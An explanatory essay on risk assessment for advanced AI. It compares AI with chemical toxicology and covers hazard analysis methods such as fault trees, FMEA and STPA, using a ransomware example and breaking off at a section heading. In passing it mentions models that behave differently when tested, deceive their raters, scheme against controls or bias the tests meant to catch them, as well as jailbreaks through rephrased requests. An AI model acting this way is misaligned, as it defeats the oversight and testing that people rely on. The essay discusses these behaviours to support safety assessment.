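# Risk assessment for advanced AI systems: methods and standards of evidence

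## What risk assessment is and what it is for

Risk assessment is the practice of working out what harm an activity or technology could cause, how likely that harm is and how bad it would be, and comparing the result with what people are prepared to accept. Nuclear engineers and aircraft makers have done it for decades, and regulators require banks to do it. Risk assessment for AI is newer. Since November 2023, when world leaders met at Bletchley Park in England to discuss the safety of the most capable AI systems, governments and AI companies have been trying to build a comparable practice with much less information to work from.

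"Advanced AI" has no fixed boundary. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Joint Statement on Risk Assessment of Advanced AI Systems* (2024) uses it as an umbrella term for frontier, general-purpose and advanced generative systems. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) starts from general-purpose AI, meaning models and systems that can do many kinds of task, unlike a program that only plays chess. It uses "frontier AI" for the especially capable part of that group. Lawmakers in the European Union wanted something they could measure and chose computing power. They presume that a general-purpose model belongs to the most heavily regulated class if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations, the basic arithmetic steps that a chip performs. The experts who chaired the drafting of the EU's safety rules for such models doubted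 that this threshold would remain suitable. In a statement that opens the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, a web edition of those rules, they assumed that the rules would apply to 5 to 15 companies, and cited estimates that hundreds of models would pass the threshold within a few years.

A model also differs from a system, which is the model together with its tools, its interface and the software around it. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) considers whole systems, which makes sense because a model that can browse the web and run commands on a computer can do things that the same model in a chat window cannot.

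The harms at issue here are the severe ones. Companies that sign the European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025), a voluntary way for makers of general-purpose AI to comply with the EU's AI Act, undertake to examine four families of them:

- Chemical and biological weapons, along with radiological and nuclear ones: AI makes it much easier for people to build or release such a weapon, or makes the weapon more destructive.
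- Cyberattack: AI enables sophisticated attacks on computer systems at large scale, including those that run power, water or hospitals.
- Large-scale manipulation: AI distorts the beliefs or behaviour of whole populations, or of the few people who take high-stakes decisions.
- Loss of control: people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down an AI system.

### From hazard to harm

The Society for Risk Analysis once set up a committee to define "risk". Kaplan (1997) recalled in *The Words of Risk Analysis* that the committee worked for four years, then gave up and suggested that each author explain their own usage. Safety engineers nevertheless share a few distinctions, which a fairly ordinary crime can illustrate.

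Suppose a company has built an AI model that could help criminals attack small firms with ransomware, malicious software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays. The hazard, or potential source of harm, is the model's skill at breaking into computer networks. The exposure is the contact between that skill and the firms it could hurt. It depends on how many criminals can use the model, how heavily, with which tools and under which safeguards, and on how many small firms have networks those criminals could reach. The pathway is the series of steps from the hazard to the harm. A man with little technical training opens an account and phrases his requests so that the model does not refuse them. He gets it to find an out-of-date program on a dental practice's server and write code to exploit a flaw in it, then encrypts the patient records and demands $40,000. The harm is what the practice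 and its patients suffer: the ransom, a week without appointments, perhaps a missed diagnosis.

Likelihood is the chance that a pathway leads to harm in a given period. Severity is the size of the harm if it occurs. Risk combines the two across all the pathways that matter.

Hazards can include more than a system's skills. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), a paper on how developers argue that their AI is safe, also treats goal misspecification as a hazard. Goal misspecification means training a system towards a target that only approximates what its developers want.

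Kaplan and Garrick (1981), in *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*, illustrated the difference between hazard and risk with an ocean crossing. The ocean is the same hazard for everyone, but crossing it in a rowboat is a great risk and crossing it on the liner Queen Elizabeth is a small one. They wrote risk as hazard divided by safeguards. This is more a figure of speech than a formula, but it shows that extra safeguards shrink a risk without ever bringing it to zero. Awareness is also a safeguard, since a driver who knows about a hole around the corner slows down. In the ransomware case, safeguards exist at both ends of the pathway, since the AI company can refuse suspicious requests and close accounts, and the dental practice can keep an offline copy of its records.

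### Three questions

For Kaplan and Garrick, a risk analysis is an answer to three questions. What can go wrong? How likely is it? If it does happen, what are the consequences? One answer consists of a scenario *s*, its probability *p* and the damage *x* that it would do. The risk is the whole set of such answers:

R = {(sᵢ, pᵢ, xᵢ)}, for i = 1, 2, …, N

In the ransomware example, s₁ might be the attack on the dental practice, and s₂ might be an attack in which one gang exploits a flaw in widely used accounting software to lock the files of thousands of firms in a weekend.

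Many engineers prefer to express risk as a single number. TU Delft's *Definition of Risk*, a university teaching text, gives the common definition: the probability of an unwanted event multiplied by its consequences. Kaplan and Garrick thought this misleading because it can give very different risks the same value. Suppose one hazard has a 1 in 10 chance each year of causing a $1 million loss, and another has a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of causing a $1 billion loss. Both come to $100,000 a year, but insurers could easily absorb the smaller loss, while the larger one might ruin a region's economy.

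Their alternative was to plot probability against consequence as a curve. The analyst defines scenarios that do not overlap, ranks them by damage, and, for each level of damage, adds up the probabilities of all scenarios at least that bad. The curve gives the chance of losing at least $1 million, at least $10 million, and so on. If the curves for two systems cross, which system is riskier depends on how much more weight a huge loss deserves than many small ones. Severe AI risks lie at the high-damage end of the curve, where probabilities are small and an average leaves out most of the important information.

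The threshold for calling a risk "severe" is a choice. California's legislators set the threshold for catastrophic risk at more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). Two thousand unconnected ransomware attacks at $1 million each would cost $2 billion in total but would probably not qualify.

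The three questions can be answered without numbers. *Quantitative Risk Analysis* (Paté-Cornell, 2025) describes qualitative assessments, in which the result may be only that a risk is "small" or bigger than some other risk. Such answers are easier to give than numerical ones but harder to check.

### Why a dangerous capability is not yet a risk

Much of what AI companies publish about risk concerns capability. In *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) found that public attempts to estimate risk mostly go no further than measuring what models can do. They object that capabilities are "sources of risks, not risks themselves". A test score shows how many tasks a model can complete, but a decision requires an estimate of how likely harm is and how severe it would be.

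Suppose a model being assessed for ransomware risk completes 70% of a set of practice break-ins. If its developer keeps it on an isolated network for twenty vetted employees, it poses little risk to dental practices. If the developer publishes the model's weights, the learned numbers needed to run a copy, any criminal with enough hardware can use it and try to remove its safeguards. The risk is much higher in the second case, though the score is the same. We also can't tell from the score whether criminals would use the model when they already have tools that work, or which firms they would target.

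The European Commission's list of risk sources in the Code includes capabilities, propensities, and what the Commission calls affordances and context. Propensities are a model's tendencies, such as a tendency to deceive. Affordances and context include the tools a model can access, the number of its users, and the balance between attackers and defenders. Propensities matter most when assessing loss of control, because a system that could evade oversight causes harm that way only if it does so.

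Evidence about capability alone can still be enough to rule out a risk. A model that cannot do any useful step of a ransomware attack adds nothing to the risk of that attack, however many criminals have access to it. Assessors can therefore stop early if they have convincing evidence that the model lacks the capability, but if the model has it, most of their work remains to be done.

The practice break-ins are evaluations, which are tests of what an AI system can do or tends to do. Risk assessment uses evaluations and other evidence to identify hazards, then estimate the risk they create, and finally judge whether that risk is acceptable. Risk management includes risk assessment as well as adding safeguards, giving named people responsibility and monitoring what happens after release. The European Commission makes the same distinction in the Code's glossary.

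Other sources use terms more loosely. Bengio and colleagues use "evaluations" to mean tests, but in the phrase "risk analysis and evaluation" they use "evaluation" to mean comparing a risk with set criteria. "Systemic risk" also has two meanings. In EU law, it is a risk specific to the most capable general-purpose models, with effects that can spread widely. Bengio and colleagues use it to mean a risk that arises when AI changes how people, organisations or societies work.

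### The decisions an assessment serves

Risk assessments inform decisions. An AI developer mainly has to decide whether to train a model, use it inside the company, release it, restrict it or withdraw it. Companies that follow the EU's Code run lighter tests at chosen points during development, carry out a full assessment at least before they put a model on the market, and keep monitoring afterwards.

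The available evidence and the exposure to risk differ from one decision to the next. Before training there is no model to test, so assessors have to extrapolate from earlier ones. During internal use the ransomware gang has no account, but a thief might copy the weights, and the system might work around the company's controls. The California Legislature's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* requires developers to address the risk of a system working around their controls before they use a frontier model extensively in-house (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). It also requires large developers to send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use.

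A developer can release a model to a small group of users first, offer it only through an online service that the developer controls, or publish the weights. It can also restrict a single ability, for instance by letting only vetted security professionals use the model to look for flaws in networks. The developer can shut down an online service, but nobody can recall weights that thousands of people have downloaded. An assessment therefore matters more before the weights are published than before a release the developer can reverse.

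Kaplan and Garrick wrote, "Considered in isolation, no risk is acceptable!" People accept a risk for the benefits that come with it, and they should not accept it if they can get the same benefits more safely. A model that can find a security flaw in a dental practice's computer systems for a criminal can also find it for the practice's IT contractor, who can then fix it. Withholding the model therefore has consequences too. Kaplan and Garrick made the same point to critics of nuclear power, arguing that any alternative to building reactors would need its own risk analysis, which would have the same gaps.

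### Chance and ignorance

Assessors can be uncertain because outcomes vary by chance or because they lack knowledge. If they knew that criminals using the model would lock the files of, on average, 2 in every 100 dental practices each year, they still would not know which practices would be hit, and the number in any particular hundred might be zero one year and four the next. Uncertainty from this chance variation is called aleatory, and no amount of study removes it. In reality, assessors also do not know whether the rate is 2 in 100, 1 in 1,000 or 1 in 10. Uncertainty from this lack of knowledge is called epistemic, and evidence can reduce it.

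Kaplan and Garrick built the distinction into their definition of risk. They used "frequency" for how often something happens over repeated trials, and "probability" for a degree of confidence given the evidence. A person about to toss a coin 10,000 times doesn't know what share will come up heads, but she can spread her confidence over the possible shares, with most of it near one half and a little on values further away because the coin may be biased. For risk, they replaced the single probability pᵢ with a curve pᵢ(φᵢ) over the possible frequencies φᵢ of each scenario. An assessor can then say that the best estimate for the dental practices is 2 in 100 a year, with 90% confidence that the rate does not exceed 5 in 100. If the upper figure were 40 in 100, the best estimate might be the same, but a sensible developer would gather more evidence or add safeguards before going ahead.

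Most of the uncertainty about advanced AI is epistemic. Touzet and colleagues attribute this to the lack of historical data, gaps in existing analysis, information that developers hold but outsiders lack, and the way developers build these systems. Developers fit billions of numbers to data rather than choosing each part for a reason, as an aircraft designer does, so they have no blueprint from which to predict what the system will do. Touzet and colleagues expect this lack of knowledge to last as long as developers build AI this way.

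Kaplan and Garrick argued that only probability will do when data are scarce, and rejected the complaint that such ignorance rules it out. They also held that two rational people with the same evidence must arrive at the same probabilities. That is hard to achieve for AI because, as Jackson and colleagues point out, experts on catastrophic AI risk disagree about the structure of the scenarios as well as the numbers in them.

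### Three recurring difficulties

The breadth of what these systems can do is one obstacle. Jackson and colleagues observe that analysts in nuclear power and aerospace can specify and bound the ways a system might fail, but that this isn't possible for a general-purpose AI system used in open-ended settings. The same model can break into networks, tutor children, draft contracts and answer questions about chemistry, and each use can lead to harm in different ways. Small changes in how people use a model can also matter. For example, researchers have bypassed models' safety training by putting a harmful request in the past tense.

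The systems being assessed also keep changing. According to Bengio and colleagues, the best AI systems improve significantly from month to month, while major laws take years to write. Even a finished model can change, because its developer or users can train it further, connect it to new tools or let it compute for longer before it answers. A finding that the ransomware model needs an expert's help at two steps of the attack applies to the version the assessors tested, with the tools they gave it.

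Finally, there are few or no past catastrophes to learn from. Ransomware attacks are common enough for police and insurers to count, but no comparable record exists for AI-assisted pandemics or AI systems that escape human control. To account for scenarios nobody has thought of, Kaplan and Garrick proposed adding an "other" category to the list of scenarios and estimating its probability from the fact that no such event has occurred in the experience so far. For reactors, that experience covers many plants over many years, but for advanced AI it covers only a few years and consists largely of systems that more capable ones have since replaced. The absence of disaster is therefore weak evidence about the next model. Policymakers face what Bengio and colleagues call the "evidence dilemma". Acting early may entrench measures that do not work, but waiting for conclusive data may leave people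 unprotected.

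## How chemical hazards are assessed, and how far AI fits the same steps

Toxicologists often have to judge a substance before anyone has fallen ill from it. Cancers can take years to appear, and for most chemicals nobody has studied the health of exposed people, so a regulator who waits for human cases may find out too late. AI assessors are in a similar position, which makes the chemical procedure an obvious one to borrow.

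That procedure dates from 1983, when a committee of the US National Research Council, which carries out studies for the National Academies, wrote a book that regulators call the Red Book. The committee concentrated on cancer and on the work of four federal agencies, including the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA). In the chapter *The Nature of Risk Assessment* (National Academies, 1983), it divided risk assessment into four steps:

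- Hazard identification: finding out whether exposure to a substance can make a disease more common.
- Dose-response assessment: working out how the frequency of the disease changes with the dose.
- Exposure assessment: measuring or estimating how much of the substance people come into contact with, how often and for how long.
- Risk characterization: combining the dose-response and exposure results to estimate how much disease to expect, and how uncertain that estimate is.

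The committee left the choice of what to do about a risk, including whether to accept it, to a separate stage called risk management.

### Evidence of a hazard

The committee accepted four kinds of evidence for identifying a hazard. It considered good studies of disease in exposed people the most convincing, but these are hard to carry out because the risk is often low and people encounter many substances at once. Animal experiments are the most common source of evidence. Quick laboratory tests can show whether a substance damages genes, but the committee thought they would rarely be enough on their own to establish whether it is a hazard. A chemical's resemblance to known carcinogens is mainly useful for deciding what to test next.

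Strong evidence that something is hazardous does not show how large the risk is. The World Health Organization's International Agency for Research on Cancer (IARC) sorts agents by the strength of the evidence that they can cause cancer. An agent can be a chemical, a virus or an occupation, such as painting. By June 2026 IARC had placed 135 agents in Group 1 (carcinogenic to humans), 98 in Group 2A (probably carcinogenic), 329 in Group 2B (possibly carcinogenic) and 498 in Group 3 (not classifiable).

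Group 1 contains tobacco, asbestos and processed meat. According to Newsweek's *Two Numbers* (2015), smoking a pack a day for a lifetime raises the risk of lung cancer 50-fold. Bernard Stewart, who chaired IARC's working group on meat, told the magazine that even worst-case estimates for meat rarely exceed a doubling of risk. IARC estimated that each 50 grams of processed meat eaten daily raises the risk of colorectal cancer by 18%, according to Country Guide's *Processed meat can cause cancer, red meat probably can*. If 40 in every 1,000 people who ate no processed meat developed the disease, about 47 in every 1,000 who ate 50 grams a day would.

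IARC's experts are sure that both tobacco and bacon can cause cancer, but tobacco is far more dangerous. In its *Monographs Q&A*, IARC warns that agents it classifies in the same group can carry very different risks, depending on how people are exposed to them and how strong the effect is. The agency used to say it evaluated carcinogenic "risks", but in 2019 it changed the word to "hazards" to match what the programme does (*Preamble*, 2019).

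The International Agency for Research on Cancer puts both tobacco and processed meat in Group 1 because there is sufficient evidence that each causes cancer, even though tobacco carries a much larger risk. Proof that an AI model can break into a small firm's network would likewise be the equivalent of a Group 1 finding, however much the model added to the risk of ransomware attacks.

### From a rat study to a reference dose

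EPA assumes that harms other than cancer and genetic mutation do not occur below a certain dose. EPA's *Reference Dose (RfD)* (1993) bases this assumption on the body's ability to compensate for some damage. An organ may have many cells that do the same job, and it fails only after losing a large share of them.

Suppose a solvent has leaked into a town's wells. In a long-term study, rats that received 10 milligrams per kilogram of body weight each day stayed healthy, while rats on the next higher dose developed liver damage. Toxicologists call the 10 mg dose the no-observed-adverse-effect level, or NOAEL. They divide it by an uncertainty factor to get the reference dose:

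Reference dose = 10 ÷ (10 × 10) = 0.1 mg per kg per day

One factor of ten allows for the possibility that people are more sensitive than rats. The other allows for differences among people, since a child or someone with liver disease may react to a dose that a healthy adult tolerates. The result is an estimate, which EPA regards as uncertain by perhaps a factor of ten, of the daily exposure that people, including sensitive groups, can probably have for a lifetime without appreciable risk. The agency still used this definition thirty years later for a group of industrial chemicals, in *GenX Tox Assessment technical factsheet March 2023 Update* (2023).

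The next step is to estimate what people in the town take in. If the water contains 0.7 mg of solvent per litre, a 70 kg adult who drinks two litres a day gets 1.4 mg, or 0.02 mg per kg. Dividing this exposure by the reference dose gives the hazard quotient:

Hazard quotient = 0.02 ÷ 0.1 = 0.2

A 10 kg child who drinks one litre a day gets 0.07 mg per kg, for a hazard quotient of 0.7. Both quotients are below 1, so harm is unlikely. EPA's *Risk Assessment for Other Effects* makes clear that hazard quotients are not probabilities, so 0.2 does not mean a 20% chance of liver damage. A quotient above 1 means that the potential for harm is growing, but does not show how many people will fall ill.

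The hazard quotient also depends on how much the assessors know. If the rat study had lasted only 90 days, they would divide by another ten to allow for effects that take longer to develop. The reference dose would fall to 0.01, and the adult's hazard quotient would rise from 0.2 to 2 at the same exposure. They would divide by a further ten if even the lowest dose tested had caused harm, because they would then have no harmless dose to start from.

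EPA acknowledged that the original choice of these factors of ten "appears to have been rather arbitrary", but pointed to a 1983 analysis of toxicity data that gave it theoretical and some experimental support. The NOAEL can also make a harmful dose look safe, because a study with few animals can easily miss an effect. Assessors can avoid some of this problem by fitting a curve to all the results and estimating the dose at which a set share of the animals, typically 5 to 10%, would respond. They then use the lower end of the statistical uncertainty around that dose, so a small, imprecise study generally leads to a more cautious limit.

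### The trouble with low doses

For cancer, EPA has usually assumed that no dose is completely safe, since changes in a single cell might start a tumour. Assessors therefore need to know how risk changes with dose at low doses, where experiments provide very little evidence. In the standard test described by the National Academies committee, one group of rats or mice receives the highest dose it can tolerate, another receives half as much and a third receives none. High doses make an effect easier to detect in a small number of animals, but people are usually exposed to much lower ones.

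Even the largest animal study on record in 1983, which used 24,000 animals, could only measure the dose that raised tumour incidence by 1%. Regulators often worry about risks between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100,000. The committee plotted five mathematical models against results from a mouse experiment. All five fit the data about equally well, but they diverged widely at the doses that mattered to regulators. The committee concluded that assessors could not choose between the models from the data alone and had to consider which ones made biological sense.

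### What changed in 2009

When the National Research Council returned to the subject in *Science and Decisions* (2009), the main complaint was that assessments took too long, and some had taken more than ten years. EPA had been assessing trichloroethylene, a solvent linked to cancer, since the 1980s and did not expect to finish until 2010. The Council's new committee kept the four steps but wanted assessors to plan them around a decision. In the town with the contaminated wells, officials would first list their options, such as filtering the water, closing the worst well or giving bottled water to families with infants. The assessors would then compare the risk under each option, in only as much detail as the choice required.

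The committee also wanted to assess cancer and other diseases in the same way. The official brief on *Science and Decisions* describes a new kind of reference dose, tied to a stated level of risk. An assessor might report, with 95% confidence, that a given dose would harm no more than 1 in 100,000 people. Officials could then compare the benefits of two filters, which they cannot do with a hazard quotient.

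A third set of recommendations concerned defaults, the assumptions (such as the factors of ten) that assessors make when they have no data on a particular chemical. The committee wanted EPA to keep its defaults, write down the ones that staff applied without stating them, and specify how much evidence would justify departing from one. It was particularly concerned about chemicals that nobody had studied properly, because assessors often left them out. At contaminated sites, a fairly short list of well-studied chemicals tended to determine the result.

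### The four steps applied to AI

The steps can be translated for the ransomware model as follows.

| Step | Solvent in the wells | Ransomware model |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard identification | Can the solvent damage the liver? | Can the model carry out, or help with, any step of an attack? |
| Dose-response assessment | How does liver damage increase with the daily dose? | How do successful attacks increase with the model's level of capability? |
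| Exposure assessment | How much do residents drink, and for how long? | Who can use the model, how much, with which tools and behind which safeguards? Which firms can they reach? |
| Risk characterization | How does residents' intake compare with a safe dose, and how sure is the answer? | How many extra attacks are likely each year, how bad would they be, and how sure is the answer? |

Of these steps, hazard identification fits AI best. People who assess AI systems have an advantage over toxicologists because they can test the system itself on the dangerous task, while toxicologists test rats in place of people. AI assessors still have to generalise from a practice computer network to a real one.

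Exposure also has a reasonable counterpart in AI, though that counterpart has two parts. EPA's current guidance, *Guidelines for Human Exposure Assessment* (2019), defines exposure as contact between an agent and the outer boundary of a person's body, such as the skin. The assessor describes how much contact there is, how often it happens and how long it lasts. The solvent reaches residents through the tap. For a ransomware attack, an assessor has to estimate both a criminal's access to the model and the criminal's later use of it against a dental practice that has never had any contact with the model.

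The match between dose and capability is much looser. A dose is the amount of a substance that enters the body, while capability is a property of the AI system, so a more capable model is more like a more potent chemical than a larger dose of the same one. The amount of help a criminal gets from the model, measured in hours of use or tasks completed, would be closer to a dose. But an hour with a model that can only explain how networks work is much less useful to the criminal than an hour with one that can break into them, and no agreed unit covers both.

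### Four ways in which AI is unlike a solvent

A solvent may break down in soil or react to form something else, but it does not adapt, and a laboratory can reproduce its chemistry. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) argues that an AI system can discover and exploit ways of failing that its designers did not foresee. It compares the assessor's task to modelling a control system that could rewrite its own logic while running. The paper discusses methods carried over from nuclear power and aerospace, but the objection applies at least as strongly to chemical assessment methods that assume a fixed molecule.

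Because people's habits are hard to predict, EPA treats them as random, with a spread estimated from population data. That works for water consumption but less well for a model with a million users of whom ten are criminals, because the average user's habits reveal almost nothing about those ten. Criminals also try to get around safeguards, whereas residents of a town with solvent in its water don't want to drink more of it. If the developer blocks one kind of request, criminals may rephrase it, open another account or move to a different model.

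Chemicals also stay the same. The 1983 committee compared its five curves using mouse data from an experiment published in 1971, which were still useful because the compound had not changed. Even the long delay over trichloroethylene did not make the early studies irrelevant. By contrast, an AI assessment that took ten years would describe a system that hardly anyone still used.

Finally, toxicologists have to consider whether a rat's liver works like a person's, but not whether a solvent behaves differently because it is being tested. Some AI systems may be able to recognise when they are being tested, an ability called evaluation awareness, and behave differently. If so, a test that finds no dangerous capability could mean that the system lacks one or that it did not show it. This matters most for hazard identification, since an assessor who finds no hazard may stop there.

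### The missing curve

These differences make a dose-response curve for AI hard to draw, even if researchers agree on a unit for the dose. To draw one, they would need to observe how often harm occurs at several levels of capability, with other conditions held steady. They have almost no such observations for catastrophic harms, and criminals' methods, firms' defences and the models themselves change while the data are being collected. Touzet and colleagues say that AI researchers still have to develop a validated way of translating laboratory results into real-world risk.

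AI assessors also tend to extrapolate in the opposite direction. Toxicologists give animals large doses and estimate the effects of smaller ones. Before training a new model, AI developers have to estimate what it will do from the performance of weaker models. If the five curves for mice diverged below the tested doses, there is little reason to trust a single curve beyond the capabilities already tested.

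Developers could avoid the curve by adapting the reference dose, but the safety margin would be hard to choose. A developer would find the most capable model that gave criminals no measurable help, then release only models some margin below it. Toxicologists can compare species to check whether ten is a sensible allowance for the differences between them. Nobody has comparable data on the difference between a practice network and a hospital's, or between a volunteer in a trial and an experienced criminal, so dividing a test score by ten would look rigorous without any evidence behind it. The "no measurable help" result would also have the same weakness as the NOAEL, since a small trial can miss a real effect.

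### Hazards that grow and people who attack

Defenders of the analogy can reply that risk assessment moved beyond inert chemicals long ago. Bacteria multiply, and EPA published a guideline in 2012 for assessing disease-causing microbes in food and water. In the early 1990s, a committee examined whether the framework could also cover risks to wildlife, which led to the National Academies' *Revision of 1983 Framework To Incorporate Ecological Risk Assessment*. Its discussion of case studies includes research relating logging patterns to the size of spotted owl populations. The committee thought this research clearly contained both exposure and dose-response assessments, so a "dose" can be something very unlike a chemical, such as the loss of forest.

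Security specialists routinely assess people who intend to cause harm. Touzet and colleagues call risk modelling that includes such an adversary "threat modeling", and cybersecurity is one of the five fields in which they look for lessons for AI. An assessor can start with what a ransomware gang wants, what skills and money it has, and which target offers the best return for the least effort, which is better than starting with a population average.

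The reply shows that risk assessment can handle hazards that grow or fight back, but it is a weaker defence of the chemical method, because specialists had to change that method to deal with them. EPA left microbes, radiation and noise out of its 2019 exposure guidelines, citing "their unique characteristics". The committee that discussed the spotted owl also remarked that the introduction of new species, which can breed and spread, did not at first seem to fit the standard definition of a risk assessment.

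Microbiology offers no help with evaluation awareness, since bacteria do not know when they are being tested. Staff vetting is a closer comparison. Applicants for sensitive jobs know they are being assessed and have reasons to make a good impression, so careful employers also check records and speak to former colleagues. AI assessors can likewise look for evidence that does not depend on how a system behaves in an obvious test, although they have far less experience of doing so.

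### What AI assessors can borrow

The most useful part of the chemical framework for AI is the order of its questions, which keeps assessors from treating a finding of hazard as an estimate of risk. AI assessors can also carry the uncertainty from each step into the final estimate, just as chemical assessors do. They can use exposure assessment too if, instead of the random habits of a population, they model the choices of people who may be trying to get around the safeguards.

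The reference dose, the factors of ten and the hazard quotient do not transfer to AI, because they rely on a measurable dose and on long experience with many substances. To link capability to harm, AI assessors need other methods, such as trials that measure how much an AI system helps people, or explicit models of each stage of an attack.

The 2009 recommendations may be easier to apply to AI than the original arithmetic. A developer can compare releasing the ransomware model to everyone, releasing it to vetted security firms and keeping it in-house, even if the absolute risk of each is very uncertain. It can also publish its default assumptions, such as that determined users will get past a safeguard until there is good evidence that they cannot. The warning about unstudied chemicals applies directly to AI. Developers have many tests for hacking and for knowledge of biology, but a risk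 for which nobody has built a test could drop out of the assessment, as an unstudied chemical can.

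## Finding the ways an AI system could cause harm

Assessors can only test for a danger that somebody has thought of, so they must first search for the ways a system could lead to harm. Engineers call this hazard analysis, and those in nuclear power, aerospace and chemical manufacturing have several methods for it. The methods differ mainly in where the search begins, and each tends to miss hazards that another would catch.

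### Working back from the harm

An analyst building a fault tree starts with the outcome to prevent, called the "top event". She asks what would have to happen for it to occur, then asks the same about each answer, and stops when the events are simple enough to need no further explanation. Each event is connected to its possible causes by an AND gate, if all of them have to happen, or an OR gate, if any one is enough. According to Jackson and colleagues, a 1975 US study of reactor accidents was the first to use the method on a large scale. *Fault Tree Handbook* (Vesely, Goldberg and colleagues, 1981) then set out the method for the US nuclear regulator.

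A small fault tree for the ransomware attack on the dental practice might look like this:

- Top event: the practice cannot open its patient records for a week. This takes all three of the following (AND):
  - B: the practice has no working offline copy.
  - The criminal gets useful help from the AI model, in either of two ways (OR):
    - R: his rephrased requests get past the model's refusals.
    - W: he runs a stolen copy of the model's weights with the safeguards removed.
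  - The criminal gets into the network, in either of two ways (OR):
    - U: the server runs an out-of-date program with a known flaw.
    - P: an employee types a password into a fake login page.

If multiplication stands for AND and addition for OR, the tree becomes a line of algebra:

Top event = B × (R + W) × (U + P) = BRU + BRP + BWU + BWP

Each of the four terms is a minimal cut set, a combination of events that is enough to cause the harm but would not be if any one event were removed. B, R, U and P together would also be enough, but that set is not minimal because the criminal needs only one way in. B appears in all four sets, so a working offline copy would block every route in the tree. Better refusals would block only two routes, since they do nothing about stolen weights.

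Fault trees help analysts answer the question "what can go wrong?" mainly through minimal cut sets (Caltais, Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg and Stoelinga, 2026, *Actual causality in fault trees*). Touzet and colleagues suggest using these sets to decide which pathways to quantify and fix first.

However, the tree includes only the causes the analyst thought of. Criminals can buy ransomware kits and attack the practice without any AI model, but the tree has no branch for that, and the algebra doesn't reveal the gap. A gang might also copy the records and threaten to publish them. The practice could still open its files, so this attack falls outside the top event, and an offline copy would not help.

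### Working forward from a first event

Event trees run in the opposite direction. The analyst picks a first event, such as a criminal asking the model for help, and follows what happens as each safeguard works or fails. Does the model refuse? If not, does the AI company notice and close the account in time? If not, does the practice's security software stop the intruder? If that fails too, can the practice restore its records? These four questions lead to five outcomes, ranging from no attack at all to a lost week. The analyst can later assign a probability to each branch.

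Analysts often combine the two methods, using a fault tree to work out why a safeguard in the event tree might fail. A bow-tie diagram joins them around one central event. In an example from Touzet and colleagues, that event is people losing effective control of a powerful AI agent. Causes such as deceptive behaviour are on the left, with barriers such as adversarial testing between them and the event. The consequences are on the right, along with measures to limit them, such as an internationally coordinated shutdown.

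Real attacks are less orderly than an event tree. Jackson and colleagues point out that attackers and defenders may respond to each other for days or weeks. Event trees also need a first event, and Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026) object in *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* that a gradual loss of control may not have one. For example, if a company gives its coding agent a few more permissions every month, there may be no single event that started the loss of control.

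### Going through the parts

In failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), engineers list the parts of a system and ask how each could fail, why, and with what effect. An extended version also ranks the failures by how severe, likely and hard to detect they are. NASA relied on FMEA and other qualitative methods for years. According to NASA's *Fault Tree Handbook with Aerospace Applications* (2002), an early estimate of the probability of mission success was unacceptably low, which discouraged the agency from attempting more such calculations until after the Challenger accident in 1986.

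FMEA suits the ordinary software around an AI model, such as the login page, the filter that screens requests and the log of user activity. It is harder to apply to the model itself. Wisakanto and colleagues compare a model with a power grid, where engineers can combine the failure rates of generators, transformers and breakers. Nobody can divide a large AI model into parts like these. Touzet and colleagues suggest an FMEA entry in which a model learns to deceive the people who rate its answers. That is a useful warning, but the failure is one of the whole model, and nobody would have found it by going through a list of parts.

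Chemical engineers often use a hazard and operability study, or HAZOP. A team goes through the plant section by section and applies guide words such as "no", "more", "less" and "reverse" to what each section is meant to do. "No flow" in a cooling pipe, for instance, might overheat the reactor. An AI company could do the same with its monitoring. If staff are supposed to review every suspicious account within an hour, the team would ask what happens if they review none, review only some, or review them a day late.

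Carlucci and colleagues decided against using HAZOP to study loss of control because the method assumes well-defined steps, each with a clear purpose, and no adversary. Unlike a review queue, a model that answers questions about almost anything has no clear purpose, so it is hard to say what would count as a deviation.

### Accidents in which nothing breaks

*STPA Introduction* (Thomas, 2024) describes a spacecraft coming in to land. Its legs vibrate as they unfold, and a sensor registers the vibration as a touchdown. The computer therefore switches off the thrusters while the craft is still in the air, and the craft crashes without any part needing to break first.

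Systems-theoretic process analysis (STPA) is a way of looking for accidents like this one. Analysts treat safety as a problem of control. They first decide which losses they want to prevent and which states of the system could lead to them. Then they draw the control structure: who or what gives commands, to whom, and what information comes back. For each command, they look for circumstances in which it would be unsafe. Thomas (2013), in *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis*, lists four possibilities, which the command to halt an AI agent can illustrate:

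- Nobody gives the command when safety requires it.
- Someone gives it when it is unsafe, perhaps halfway through a security update.
- It comes too early or too late.
- It ends too soon or lasts too long, as when staff restart the agent before they have fixed the problem.

Finally, the analysts work out how each unsafe command could come about.

Carlucci and colleagues applied STPA to a generic AI developer that uses a coding agent internally. They reconstructed the company from public documents and gave its control structure three controllers: a safety and security team, a software engineer and the agent itself. One hazard they found was a halt command that arrives after the agent has done damage. This could happen even if everyone is following the rules, because the safety team sees the danger but has to wait for approval, or because the warning is stuck in a queue.

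Thomas (2012), in *Extending and Automating a Systems-Theoretic Hazard Analysis for Requirements Generation and Analysis*, criticizes fault trees for overlooking flawed requirements, software errors and bad interactions between components. Analysts miss these problems partly because the method does not specifically prompt them to look. An analyst could easily add "the halt command comes too late" to a fault tree, but she may not think of it, whereas STPA requires her to consider the timing of every command.

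Carlucci and colleagues also used the functional resonance analysis method (FRAM), in which analysts ask how small, normal variations in work could add up to a hazard. They noticed that human reviewers receive the agent's code together with its explanation of the code, so even a careful reviewer may confirm the explanation rather than judge the code independently. Over months, the agent's work also becomes part of the codebase, including the tests the company uses to check later work, so any systematic bias in the agent could affect the tests meant to catch it.

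Carlucci and colleagues had no operational data to confirm that these possible hazards occur, and they deliberately did not rank the hazards. They expect that other analysts with the same documents would draw different control structures and find different hazards. FRAM has a further limitation for AI because it assumes that nobody is deliberately working against the controls, and a scheming system might do so.

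### Methods made for AI

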